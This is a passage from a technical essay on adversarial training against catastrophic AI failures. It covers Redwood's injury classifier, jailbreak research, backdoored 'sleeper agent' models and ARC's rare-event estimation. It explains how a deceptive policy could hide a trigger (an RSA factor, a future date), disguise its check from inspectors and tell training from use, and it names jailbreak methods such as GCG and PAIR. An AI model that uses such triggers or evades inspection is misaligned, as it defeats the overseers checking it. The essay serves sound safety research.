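$$\hat F = \frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)}$$

where the sums cover the completions y that the classifier accepted, and c(x,y) is 1 if people labelled the completion injurious and 0 otherwise. If the classifier accepts only one completion in 20 for some prompt, a miss on that prompt counts 20 times as much as a miss on a prompt where it accepts everything.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Filtered sentences with an injury (95% interval) | Harmless snippets rejected |
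|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stories | 2 | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% (0–0.0100%) | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% (0–0.0080%) | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) | 24.5% |

Filtering cut the injury rate from 2.4% to a few thousandths of a percent. The strict threshold let the original classifier achieve nearly all of this reduction before any adversarial training. The differences between the four classifiers are each based on only two or three missed injuries, too few to show whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

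Even for a single classifier, the paper says the intervals around its estimates are probably too narrow, because the sample could easily have left out a few missed injuries on heavily weighted prompts. Weights went up to 100, and one more miss at that weight would have raised the estimate for the final classifier from about 0.002% to roughly 0.1%.

The misses were mostly ambiguous. The final classifier's two misses were the remark about how Logan had looked and a mention of somebody's "past life", which technically implies a death. The researchers considered only one miss clearly injurious, the line about Alex, and the final classifier caught it.

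Random testing could not have confirmed Christiano's ten nines, a failure rate below one in ten billion. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would need about 30 billion random examples without a single failure, which would cost around $10 billion to label at Redwood's rates. Measuring such a low failure rate requires some method other than counting failures.

### The retraction

Redwood later decided that it had presented these results too favourably. It added a note saying so to the top of its announcement, and dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, expressed regret for "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". (dmz is Ziegler's forum account.) The team had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury. But injuries still turned up in random samples, adversarial training hadn't reduced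 their rate, and the classifier still missed some blatant ones.

One memorable example came from Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, who used the rewriting tool after publication. His prompt describes a couple enjoying flowers in a garden. In the completion, the man's eyes explode and he snaps out a list of boats and spying methods before dying instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. Thomas needed about 40 minutes to find it. The paper's appendix contains a similar example, in which a character's heart explodes, that took a researcher about an hour to find.

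Contractors hadn't found anything like this, which dmz attributes to their instructions. Redwood had asked them to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they moved towards borderline cases. The classifier was then trained on text that only hinted at injury, and not on the most blatant failures. Paying contractors for the severity of what they found might have worked better.

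Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. dmz suspects that the classifier became more likely to flag text with telltale signs of the attacks, such as odd word choices, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. If so, part of the doubling in attack time reflects the classifier's familiarity with one tool. More frequent retraining might have forced attackers to write examples that looked like ordinary text.

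The classifier was also small. When the team replaced the strict threshold with an ordinary one of 0.5, it classed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds of them injurious. It had barely learned to recognise these injuries, and its limited protection against them came from small differences among very low scores.

A more capable model might do better. Quintin Pope, a commenter, gave Thomas's example to GPT-3, which missed the injury when he asked about it directly but found it when he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he had built the example to fool one particular classifier, so he wasn't surprised that another model got it right. He said the relevant test is how quickly an attacker can find failures in the new model. Pope agreed that this would be interesting, and pointed out that GPT-3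 had also failed until it reasoned step by step.

Many of the project's choices might have been wrong, so dmz doesn't treat it as proof that adversarial training fails. It is better evidence that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness on a hard task.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Christiano thought the analogy between this task and deception was surprisingly good, because both should be easy for the model. A system doesn't need to learn much about the world to notice that someone has been stabbed, or to refrain from killing everyone. The difficulty is getting it to do so on every input. But the classifier often seems not to have understood what it was reading, so the assumption that the task would be easy for it didn't hold up well.

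There was also a difference that Christiano had pointed out in advance. A model that lets an injury through is making an honest mistake, whereas a deceptive policy would fail on purpose. He thought this and related differences made the project perhaps half as useful, rather than a hundred times less. (He was also unsure whether developers should train on the failures they find, or only use them as a warning.)

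Deliberate failures could be harder to find than honest mistakes, but they are easier for a model to avoid. An honest mistake happens wherever the model is confused, and attackers can find the confusion by trying variations and watching the score. A deceptive policy could fail only when it sees a signal that no attacker would think of or be able to produce, so a search like Redwood's might find nothing. But a policy that fails deliberately is able to behave well. dmz gives the example of an AI system that hacks its own data centre and feeds the operators false readings. No system does that by accident, and one with the right incentives can avoid it more easily than a confused classifier can avoid errors, however strong the classifier's incentives.

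For this reason dmz wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that require competence. Redwood could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures and trained the generator to avoid them. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it couldn't write such a description, and one that did fail would presumably be capable enough to learn not to. That experiment would also have trained a policy on a detector's judgements, which Redwood didn't do. The team chose to work first on simpler tasks where a program can check for failures, since these give results much faster than tasks that need human labelling.

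### Safety classifiers since 2022

Developers use trained classifiers to stop people from extracting dangerous information from language models. This work shows how robust a learned detector can be with more resources, although the task differs from judging a policy's own plans. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that could get answers to most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An improved version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, whereas Redwood's filter rejected a quarter of harmless text.

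Other work is less reassuring. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences, including several filters, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies and colleagues used an automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack needs only whether the classifier flagged each attempt, while Redwood's contractors could see their classifier's exact score. But it sets off many flags before it succeeds, so a company that monitors for bursts of flags has a chance to cut the attacker off.

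## When the adversary cannot produce the input

Redwood's contractors could write any text they wanted classified, but an adversary can't always do that. A detector evaluates only the outputs that the policy is made to produce, so even a detector with no false negatives can't catch a failure that no training input triggers.

Christiano's standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, and nobody has published them. Checking a proposed answer is easy, since a computer can multiply two numbers of that size in well under a second. Suppose a policy treats every input as follows:

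1. Look for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to RSA-2048.
2. If the input contains them, act catastrophically.
3. If it doesn't, behave well.

The adversary could read this program and understand exactly what input would trigger it, but it couldn't write that input without factoring the number, so the policy would pass every test. Years later somebody might publish the factors, perhaps after building a large quantum computer, and the policy could then fail when it reads them in a news story.

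Failed attacks are no evidence against a trigger the adversary cannot produce. A policy with an RSA trigger would pass every test, just as a safe policy would, so a developer who put the chance of such a trigger at 10% before a million tests should still put it at 10% afterwards.

Christiano admitted that the example is contrived, but he also described a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The twentieth then takes about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years. Conditions in the outside world are far more complicated than any training process, and they can trigger the thirtieth failure at any time.

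A policy that fails at random is easier to catch. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who studied the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, analysed that case in 2019. Suppose the policy behaves well at each step with the same unknown probability p, and its developers start out treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If they then see n good steps in training, the chance of at least one failure in m steps of use is

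$$1-\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

With a million steps of training and 10,000 of use, that is about 1%. With a million of each, it is 50%. AI systems usually run for longer in use than in training, so the result is only weakly reassuring even where it applies.

This changes only a little if the policy chooses its failure rate. Suppose the developers catch any failure in training, and the policy aims to fail at least once in use. If the two periods are equally long, its best rate gives it an even chance of surviving training and then an even chance of failing in use, or 25% overall. If training is 100 times as long as use, its best overall chance is about 0.4%. But this assumes that each step of use is like a step of training. The RSA policy avoids being caught in training because one input in use is unlike anything in training, and the policy can recognize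 that input.

### Telling training from use

Even without cryptography, a deceptive policy could use the date to judge whether training is over, as Hubinger suggests. If developers train the policy partly on text from the web, the latest date it has seen is a good clue, and the policy could behave well until it sees a later one.

An adversary can beat a crude version of this trigger by typing a future date into the prompt. Another policy might also require corroboration, such as consistent news reports from that date, which are much harder to fake. Triggers therefore vary in how hard they are for the adversary to produce, and the RSA factors are the hardest. In every case, the adversary has to produce the trigger in advance, while the policy only has to recognise it when it arrives.

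Hubinger and colleagues designed a language model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor. They found that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

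Suppose the adversary finds prompts that set off the bad behaviour by accident because they slightly resemble the trigger. Training on those prompts penalises the policy for misfiring. The policy can avoid the penalty by losing the behaviour, or by showing it on a narrower set of prompts that still includes the trigger. If nobody tries the real trigger, a detector returns 0 in both cases, so training does not favour losing the behaviour.

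The researchers planted this backdoor themselves, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training would produce one. It does show that the problem also arises with triggers that are easy to type, such as "2024", if the adversary doesn't think of them. Until it does, training against the wrong prompts may do harm.

Hubinger considered targeting the policy's ability to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. This would require a way to read the policy's beliefs about both. Overseers could then use the policy only in situations that it thinks are likely to occur in training, or try to train it until the two sets of beliefs match. At best, the calculation for random failures would apply again, which still leaves a risk.

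### Describing the input instead

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can describe an input instead of producing one. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The developers penalise the policy if it would behave badly on an input that fits the description.

Christiano pairs this with his standard of acceptable behaviour, which must satisfy two conditions. Developers should be happy with any policy that always meets the standard and earns a high average reward, and meeting the standard shouldn't make a hard task much harder.

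Acceptable behavior includes honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest. Christiano calls an honest mistake, such as miscalculating the load on a bridge, a benign failure, and he calls deliberate sabotage a malign one. A benign failure can still kill people. He thinks it may be impossible to rule out benign failures on every conceivable input, but that a policy could plausibly never turn its abilities against its users.

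The second condition explains why the standard has to be so lenient. If acceptable policies could never make a serious error, there might be no useful acceptable policy for a difficult engineering job. But an honest assistant can avoid ever sabotaging a bridge without becoming less useful.

Using pseudo-inputs adds two requirements that are in tension. It must be easy enough for the policy to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the policy behaves unacceptably, if any exists. Looser descriptions help the adversary. But if the adversary may describe anything, it can offer "a set of inputs that would make the policy want to kill everyone". No policy could pass, since the description already includes the failure. Christiano would therefore restrict the form of descriptions to allow "an input that contains X" but exclude the previous example.

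A restriction on form doesn't settle whether any real input fits the adversary's description. The adversary might describe an input containing a proof of something false, and penalising a policy for its response to an impossible input makes no sense. One could ask the adversary to prove that a fitting input exists. It could do so for RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number isn't prime and so has factors, even though they don't know what the factors are.

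A deceptive policy could get around that rule by picking a trigger that nobody can prove exists. For example, SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a string of 512 bits, and cryptographers strongly suspect, but can't prove, that some text produces all zeros. A policy could wait for such a text. This trigger would probably never go off, because nobody expects anyone to ever find one. But other conditions that haven't been proven possible may still occur later, and a rule that demands proof would prevent the adversary from using them.

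### Weighing descriptions by how likely they are

Hubinger replaced the restriction with a probability. In his version, a pseudo-input α is a condition that each input either meets or doesn't, and an overseer estimates two things. One is how likely an input that meets α is to turn up in use. The other is how likely the policy is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty L is the product:

$$L = P[\alpha(x)]\times P[C(M(x))=1 \mid \alpha(x)]$$

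Here x is an input the policy M receives in use, α(x) means that x fits the description, and C(M(x)) = 1 means that M's behaviour on x is unacceptable. The adversary looks for the α that maximizes L, and training changes M to reduce L.

This product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour, so it can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour. It equals that total if α covers every failure, as it would if the adversary submitted "an input on which M behaves unacceptably". The second factor would then be 1 and L would be the whole probability of failure, which the overseer would have to work out without help. Hubinger allows this but still sees a use for the adversary, because a good description points the overseer at something it might have missed, and because developers can train the adversary directly to make L as high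 as possible.

For the RSA policy, let x be everything the policy will see over its period of use, and suppose the adversary submits "x contains the factors of RSA-2048". Suppose also that the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody publishes the factors and the policy reads them. The overseer understands the policy well enough to be 95% sure that it would then act catastrophically. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which is large enough to push training strongly towards removing the trigger, even though nobody has factored RSA-2048. If training does remove the trigger and the overseer can tell, the 95% might drop to 0.1% and the penalty to 0.0002. The 20% stays the same because it depends on the world and not on the policy.

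For the SHA-512 trigger, the first factor is practically zero, so the penalty is too, whatever the policy would do. The same is true of proofs of false statements. The formula therefore needs no separate rule against impossible and absurd inputs.

It matters that x covers the whole period of use. If x were a single input, and one input in a billion contained the factors, the penalty would be less than one in a billion. A penalty that small would barely affect training, just as a rare failure barely affects training on an average score.

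### Judging behaviour that nobody can observe

In Redwood's project the detector evaluated finished sentences, whereas in relaxed adversarial training it receives a policy and a description of a kind of input, and must predict what the policy would do on such an input. With the RSA policy, the detector has no output to evaluate because nobody can write the input.

A detector that only recognises catastrophes can't do this, however accurate it is. Somebody has to look inside the policy, find the part that multiplies numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, and work out what happens if they match. Alignment researchers use the terms transparency and interpretability for understanding a network from its internal workings.

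Christiano gives a reason for some hope, at least for malign failures. Training makes a network capable by rewarding what it does on training inputs, so a part that never does anything on those inputs has no way to become intelligent. To carry out a competent plan against its users, a policy would have to use abilities that it also uses in training. It would also have to check during training whether to act on the plan. The RSA policy, for example, checks every input for the factors, including all the harmless ones, and an inspector could in principle detect this check.

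He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only check the answers, they may conclude that humans faithfully solve any problem they are given. But if they could see inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they had a chance to escape.

The policy could hide the RSA check from an inspector by scrambling it to look like ordinary computation, and working out whether two circuits compute the same thing generally takes a great deal of computing power. Hubinger also describes a policy that isn't deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. To catch it by inspection now, an overseer would have to predict a conclusion that the policy hasn't reached.

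Hubinger gives the overseer's work to an amplified version of the policy, here a team of people and copies of M. The same team plays the adversary and makes both probability estimates. This is appealing because a team that includes M should have access to any information M has about triggers. But the team's judgments are only as trustworthy as M, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem.

He suggests that developers save a copy of the policy at every step of training and use a copy they trust to examine later ones. If they find unacceptable behaviour, they search back for the step where it began and retrain from just before it, with a correction. This works only if the policy can't learn to deceive its overseer between two inspections.

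Suppose the recursion problem is solved, and the developers accept a policy only when the overseer estimates the chance of unacceptable behaviour at below one in a million. An honest overseer has no grounds for such a low estimate before it examines a new policy, and might start at 1%. A deceptive policy then has to persuade the overseer to lower its estimate by a factor of 10,000, and the overseer can block the policy just by remaining unconvinced. Hubinger thinks remaining unconvinced shouldn't be too hard.

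A safe policy has to lower the estimate by the same factor, which it can do only if the overseer can see enough of its workings to rule out a trigger. Otherwise it fails the inspection along with the deceptive policy. Hubinger therefore concludes that the scheme depends mostly on transparency. There has to be a policy that is acceptable, good at its task, not too hard to find, and open enough for an overseer to verify all this. The overseer also has to know more about the policy than the policy knows about itself. If no transparency method makes this possible, he thinks the approach is unlikely to work.

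He sketches two ways to do this. Developers might build the policy with its model of the world in one part and its objective in another, check that nothing has leaked between them, and then read the objective. Or they might train a system that only makes predictions and has no objective, and people would use its predictions to decide what to do. In 2019 both were research ideas rather than working methods.

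### Attacking the policy's internal state

Christiano had listed the cruder option of letting the adversary change some of the policy's internal computation directly. Latent adversarial training has become the practical form of this idea. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. An adversary who can't write the factors of RSA-2048 might still alter the activations so that later layers react as if the factors had been in the input.

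Write f for the early layers and g for the rest, so that the model turns an input x into g(f(x)). The attacker adds a small change δ to the activations, and the developers train the model to behave well anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\mathcal L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

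where θ stands for the model's parameters, y is a harmless answer to x and ỹ a harmful one. The loss 𝓛 is low when the model finds an answer likely. The attacker chooses δ to make the harmful answer likely and the harmless one unlikely, and training then adjusts θ to reverse this. The limit ε caps the size of the change. In that implementation it is 6, the attacker gets 16 steps of search each time, and training lasts 500 steps.

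The earlier, untargeted form leaves out ỹ. The attacker only tries to push the model away from the right answer (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025), so the developers don't need to know what kind of failure they are looking for. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it on image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators to remove planted backdoors and defend against types of attack held out of training. The untargeted form usually made models both more robust to new attacks and more accurate on normal data than ordinary adversarial training did.

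Sheshadri and colleagues introduced the targeted form because developers often know roughly what they want to prevent. In their main test, they tried to make chat models resist jailbreaks. They had one language model write harmful requests, a second comply with them, and a third refuse them, so that each request had a harmful and a harmless answer. They then trained Llama-3-8B to prefer the refusals, with or without an attacker that altered its activations at four layers and its embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text before the first layer. The attacker could alter only the activations for the request, not those for the answer.

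Afterwards they attacked the models in six ways. Some attacks are simple, such as putting the first words of a compliant answer in the model's mouth. Others use a second model to reword the request, or a search program to find strings of characters that break down the refusal. The results, averaged over three training runs, were:

| | Original model | Plain refusal training | With attacks on embeddings and activations |
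|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer begun by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| String search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| String search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first six rows show how often the attack succeeded. None of these attacks appeared in training, so the gains carried over to inputs that the developers hadn't produced, which is the purpose of relaxed adversarial training. The gains came with a small loss of general knowledge. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks on activations, because the model in the last column also faced attacks on its embeddings.

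The latent method also takes far less computation than R2D2, which generates real attack strings during training. In the researchers' comparison on the older Llama-2-7B, R2D2 took about 6,560 times as much computation as plain refusal training. The latent method took nine times as much, and its results were at least as good as R2D2's on all but one measure. The researchers still found ways to jailbreak the trained Llama-3 model by experimenting with prompts by hand.

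Fixed pairs of answers, rather than a detector's judgments, defined what the attacker aimed for and what the model was trained to avoid. Only the evaluation used a detector, a program based on GPT-4o that decided whether each attack had succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it called successful were false positives. The true success rates may therefore be lower than the ones in the table.

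Fixed pairs are fine for a model that might explain how to build a bomb, because people know what such an answer looks like. They replace a detector less well if the model is deceptive, because its developers would have to guess what it was planning. The untargeted form doesn't require that guess, but when Sheshadri and colleagues tried it against jailbreaks, it did about as well as the targeted form on some attacks and much worse on others.

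They also tested the method on backdoors, without knowing the trigger and with only a vague idea of the response, and concluded that it removed them more effectively than an existing method on its own. Their suggestion that it is a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents* seems too strong, because people had planted these backdoors too, and one of the triggers was just the name of a houseplant written as a single word. For that backdoor, the treated model's average quality score on ordinary prompts was also lower than under the existing method alone (3.08 compared with 3.56), though both were above the untreated model's 2.64.

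Researchers have continued to use the technique while trying to reduce the resources it needs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lightweight version as an alternative to updating all of a model's parameters during adversarial training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) replaces harmful requests with statements from a personality questionnaire. The attacker pushes the model towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. The questionnaire's answer key therefore serves as the detector, although it does not judge whether an output is catastrophic.

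Whether the attack works on the RSA policy depends on how the network represents having found the factors. If it uses one strong signal passed between layers, an attacker could switch that signal on with a small δ, see the catastrophic behaviour and let training remove it. If the policy spread the check over many layers, the attacker might need a larger δ than ε allows. The developers could raise ε, but this limit is also the only thing in the method that keeps the attacker to situations that could really arise, which is the role of Hubinger's first factor. With a high enough ε, the attacker can force a harmful answer out of a policy that has no trigger at all.

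## Estimating the probability that the detector fires

ARC's approach lets the adversary propose a distribution of inputs instead of a single input or a change to the policy's internal state. An algorithm then estimates how often the policy would trigger the detector on inputs from that distribution. If the estimate is good enough, it can reveal a danger even if nobody has found an input that causes a catastrophe.

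ARC treats the policy M and the detector C as one function, written C∘M, which takes an input x and returns C(M(x)). If both are neural networks, C∘M is a longer neural network. The probability of a flag is the share of inputs from D on which this longer network returns 1, and estimating it is a well-defined mathematical problem.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the training as a contest. The adversary adjusts D to raise the probability of a flag, and the developers adjust M to lower it:

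$$\min_M\ \max_D\ \Pr_{x\sim D}[\,C(M(x))=1\,]$$

If D is a list of inputs written by the adversary, this is ordinary adversarial training, because the developers can run the policy on each input and count how many times the detector fires. A broader D can include catastrophic inputs that the adversary couldn't have picked out.

Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a policy that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. An adversary could write fake news articles from 2032, but it would probably get details wrong, such as the president's name, and a capable policy would notice. So the adversary uses a D that describes an article in which the president's name and other uncertain details are random. Nearly every such article will look fake, but one of them might convince the policy, and nobody has to identify that article.

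Suppose the estimator identifies three neurons in the policy that each detect one detail, and shows that the policy misbehaves if all three are active. It can report a probability of misbehavior above zero even if nobody has ever seen the three active together. Training can then reduce that probability.

### Multiplying instead of counting

ARC illustrates the possible saving with a detector that fires only if an output meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent for inputs drawn from D. The probability of a flag is therefore

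$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Random sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one flag. According to ARC, estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about 3 million runs, or a million per condition.

With that many runs, one would expect to see each condition only once, which isn't enough for a dependable estimate. With a million runs per condition, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the three never occurs, which makes the product zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error of the product falls to about 17%. Sampling would still need roughly 100 billion times as many runs to be that precise.

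The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one feature of the input caused all three, they would always occur together, so the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. In the example, ARC assumes that somebody understands M and D well enough to know that the conditions are independent.

For a real network, ARC imagines this understanding as a formal explanation that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use the explanation to compute the estimate. Most interpretability research instead looks for a partial account that people can follow.

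The estimate may not have to be precise to be useful. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a policy to take by chance. A policy that sometimes decides to build a doomsday device will therefore do so far more often than one that could only produce the plans by accident. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand might still distinguish the two policies, unless it missed the decision itself, as it could if it wrongly assumed independence.

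### Following a distribution through the layers

In 2024, ARC described a way to compute such an estimate for a general network. The algorithm sends an approximate description of all the inputs in D through the layers of C∘M, instead of a single input.

The simplest version describes the activations at every layer with a multivariate Gaussian distribution. This gives each activation a bell curve, and a covariance matrix records which activations tend to rise and fall together. The estimate takes four steps:

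1. The adversary chooses a mean μ₀ and a covariance matrix Σ₀ for the inputs.
2. The algorithm calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's output when its input follows that Gaussian.
3. It describes the output with a new Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and repeats the calculation for each later layer.
4. At the end, it reads off the probability that C∘M returns 1.

The developers never run the policy on a particular input. The adversary searches for the μ₀ and Σ₀ that give the highest estimate, and training then changes M to lower that estimate.

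Step 3 is an approximation because a layer's true output is usually not Gaussian (a bell curve). For example, a ReLU, a very common type of neuron, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. The algorithm would approximate that output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation. The true chance that the output exceeds 4 is about one in 32,000, but under the Gaussian it is about one in 3 billion. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about 90,000 after a single neuron.

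When ARC published this approach, a commenter pointed out that researchers use nearly identical techniques to certify that networks are robust to small input changes, and often get very weak results. ARC replied that it wants a best guess rather than a guarantee. Guaranteed bounds have to cover the worst combination of values at every layer, so they soon become too wide to be useful. A best guess can avoid this problem, but ARC conceded that it is hard to know whether the guess is reasonable, especially once developers train against it.

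ARC also considered describing activations as sums of many independent features, each of which might represent something recognisable. The usual method for choosing features favours those that matter on typical inputs. This method might leave out a "lethality" feature, which could be very informative about catastrophes but is nearly useless for describing ordinary engineering projects. ARC listed finding a better criterion for choosing features as a major open question.

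A deeper problem is that working one layer at a time loses track of how the network computed each number. ARC shows this with a function h that looks random and returns 1 on half of all inputs. The network has two layers:

$$f_1(x)=(x,\,h(x)),\qquad f_2(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h(x)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first layer calculates h(x) and passes it on as y. The second calculates h(x) again and checks that the two match. They always match, so the network always returns 1. But h is too complicated for the algorithm to work out how y depends on x, so it treats y and the recalculated h(x) as independent coin flips and estimates a 0.5 probability that they match.

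Errors of a factor of two can multiply. If a detector fired only when 20 comparisons of this kind all came out equal, and the algorithm treated them as independent, the algorithm would estimate a probability of about one in a million for an event that always happens. Repeated calculations are likely in practice. For example, a detector that checks a bridge design may recalculate the same loads as the policy that produced the design.

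In this example, the algorithm would get the right answer if it accounted for the fact that both layers compute the same thing. ARC concluded that an estimator has to consider all the layers together, but found a problem with that too. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 1 on exactly one of a trillion inputs or on none, and finding out which takes an impractical amount of computation. A sensible estimate of the chance that it returns 1 is one in 2 trillion. If the estimator may only consider activations that some real input produces, it can't give that estimate without finding the input.

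If the estimator considered activations that no input produces, a policy that checks its own work for consistency would appear to have some chance of failing checks that always pass. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any complete distribution fit them all.

No practical method is likely to be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least as hard as some problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. ARC gives the example of a policy that acts catastrophically if its input satisfies a long logical formula. Suppose the formula has 100 clauses, and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives

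$$(7/8)^{100}\approx 1.6\times10^{-6}$$

This is a reasonable guess if somebody chose the formula at random, but it could be far too low if training chose the formula because many inputs satisfy it. ARC hopes to avoid this error by using information from the training process. Training found the formula with limited computation, so a parallel process with similar resources might be able to record how the formula came about.

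### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers, which were small enough for them to check the answers by brute force. In place of a catastrophe detector, they used a test C that returned 1 if the model ranked a chosen token, such as "tree", above every other possible next token.

Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, including random English words, random hexadecimal characters, and capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:". Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure the true probability of each output token. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

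Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost never give a useful estimate. The "true" values are also rough for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which deliberately looks where the rare output is more likely and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, then

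$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[C(M(x))=1]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right]$$

Suppose q makes every relevant input 10 million times as likely as p does, and one draw in ten from q produces the target token. Each success then counts as one ten-millionth, so the estimate is one in 100 million.

The simpler importance sampling method raises the probability of input tokens that tend to increase the target's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens are the same. The more sophisticated method repeatedly changes one token of an input, favouring changes that raise the target's score. It adapts this search from GCG, a program for finding jailbreaks.

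The other two methods were forms of activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to what the model does on ordinary inputs and extends it to cases that never came up. The basic version measures how far the target token is from ranking first on each input and fits a bell curve to those gaps. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the activations just before the model's final step and splits each set into two parts, a and b. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every a with every b. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one.

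Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The score is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one ten times too high, and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. It penalizes underestimates more, which suits a measure of danger. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Developers wouldn't know the probabilities of real catastrophes, but they might be able to fit the formula on milder rare events.

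According to Hilton, importance sampling performed best, quadratic logit decomposition came in the middle, and plain sampling and the bell-curve method did worst. The result for quadratic logit decomposition shows that assuming independence can provide some information about events that never appear in the sample.

But the best-performing methods depend on finding inputs that produce the rare output, so they are likely to fail in the cases where adversarial training fails. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation for this reason, even though it performed worse. The experiment was also a limited test of looking inside a model, because quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last hidden layer. Hilton acknowledges that the methods ARC hopes for would have to use earlier layers much more.

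*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measured how likely each query in a test set was to produce a given harmful behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. The paper used this trend to forecast behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested. Such a forecast is useful when later queries resemble the tested ones, but it would not account for a trigger unlike anything in the test set.

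### ARC's attempt to beat sampling

ARC then turned to networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. In 2025 it organised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same amount of time, as long as the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters.

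The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't formally defined. It means roughly that the estimator must work out the network's behaviour from its structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes strings of 100 bits, and a simple analysis suggests an average output of zero. Somebody tries 100 inputs, and the network returns 1 on all of them. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would return

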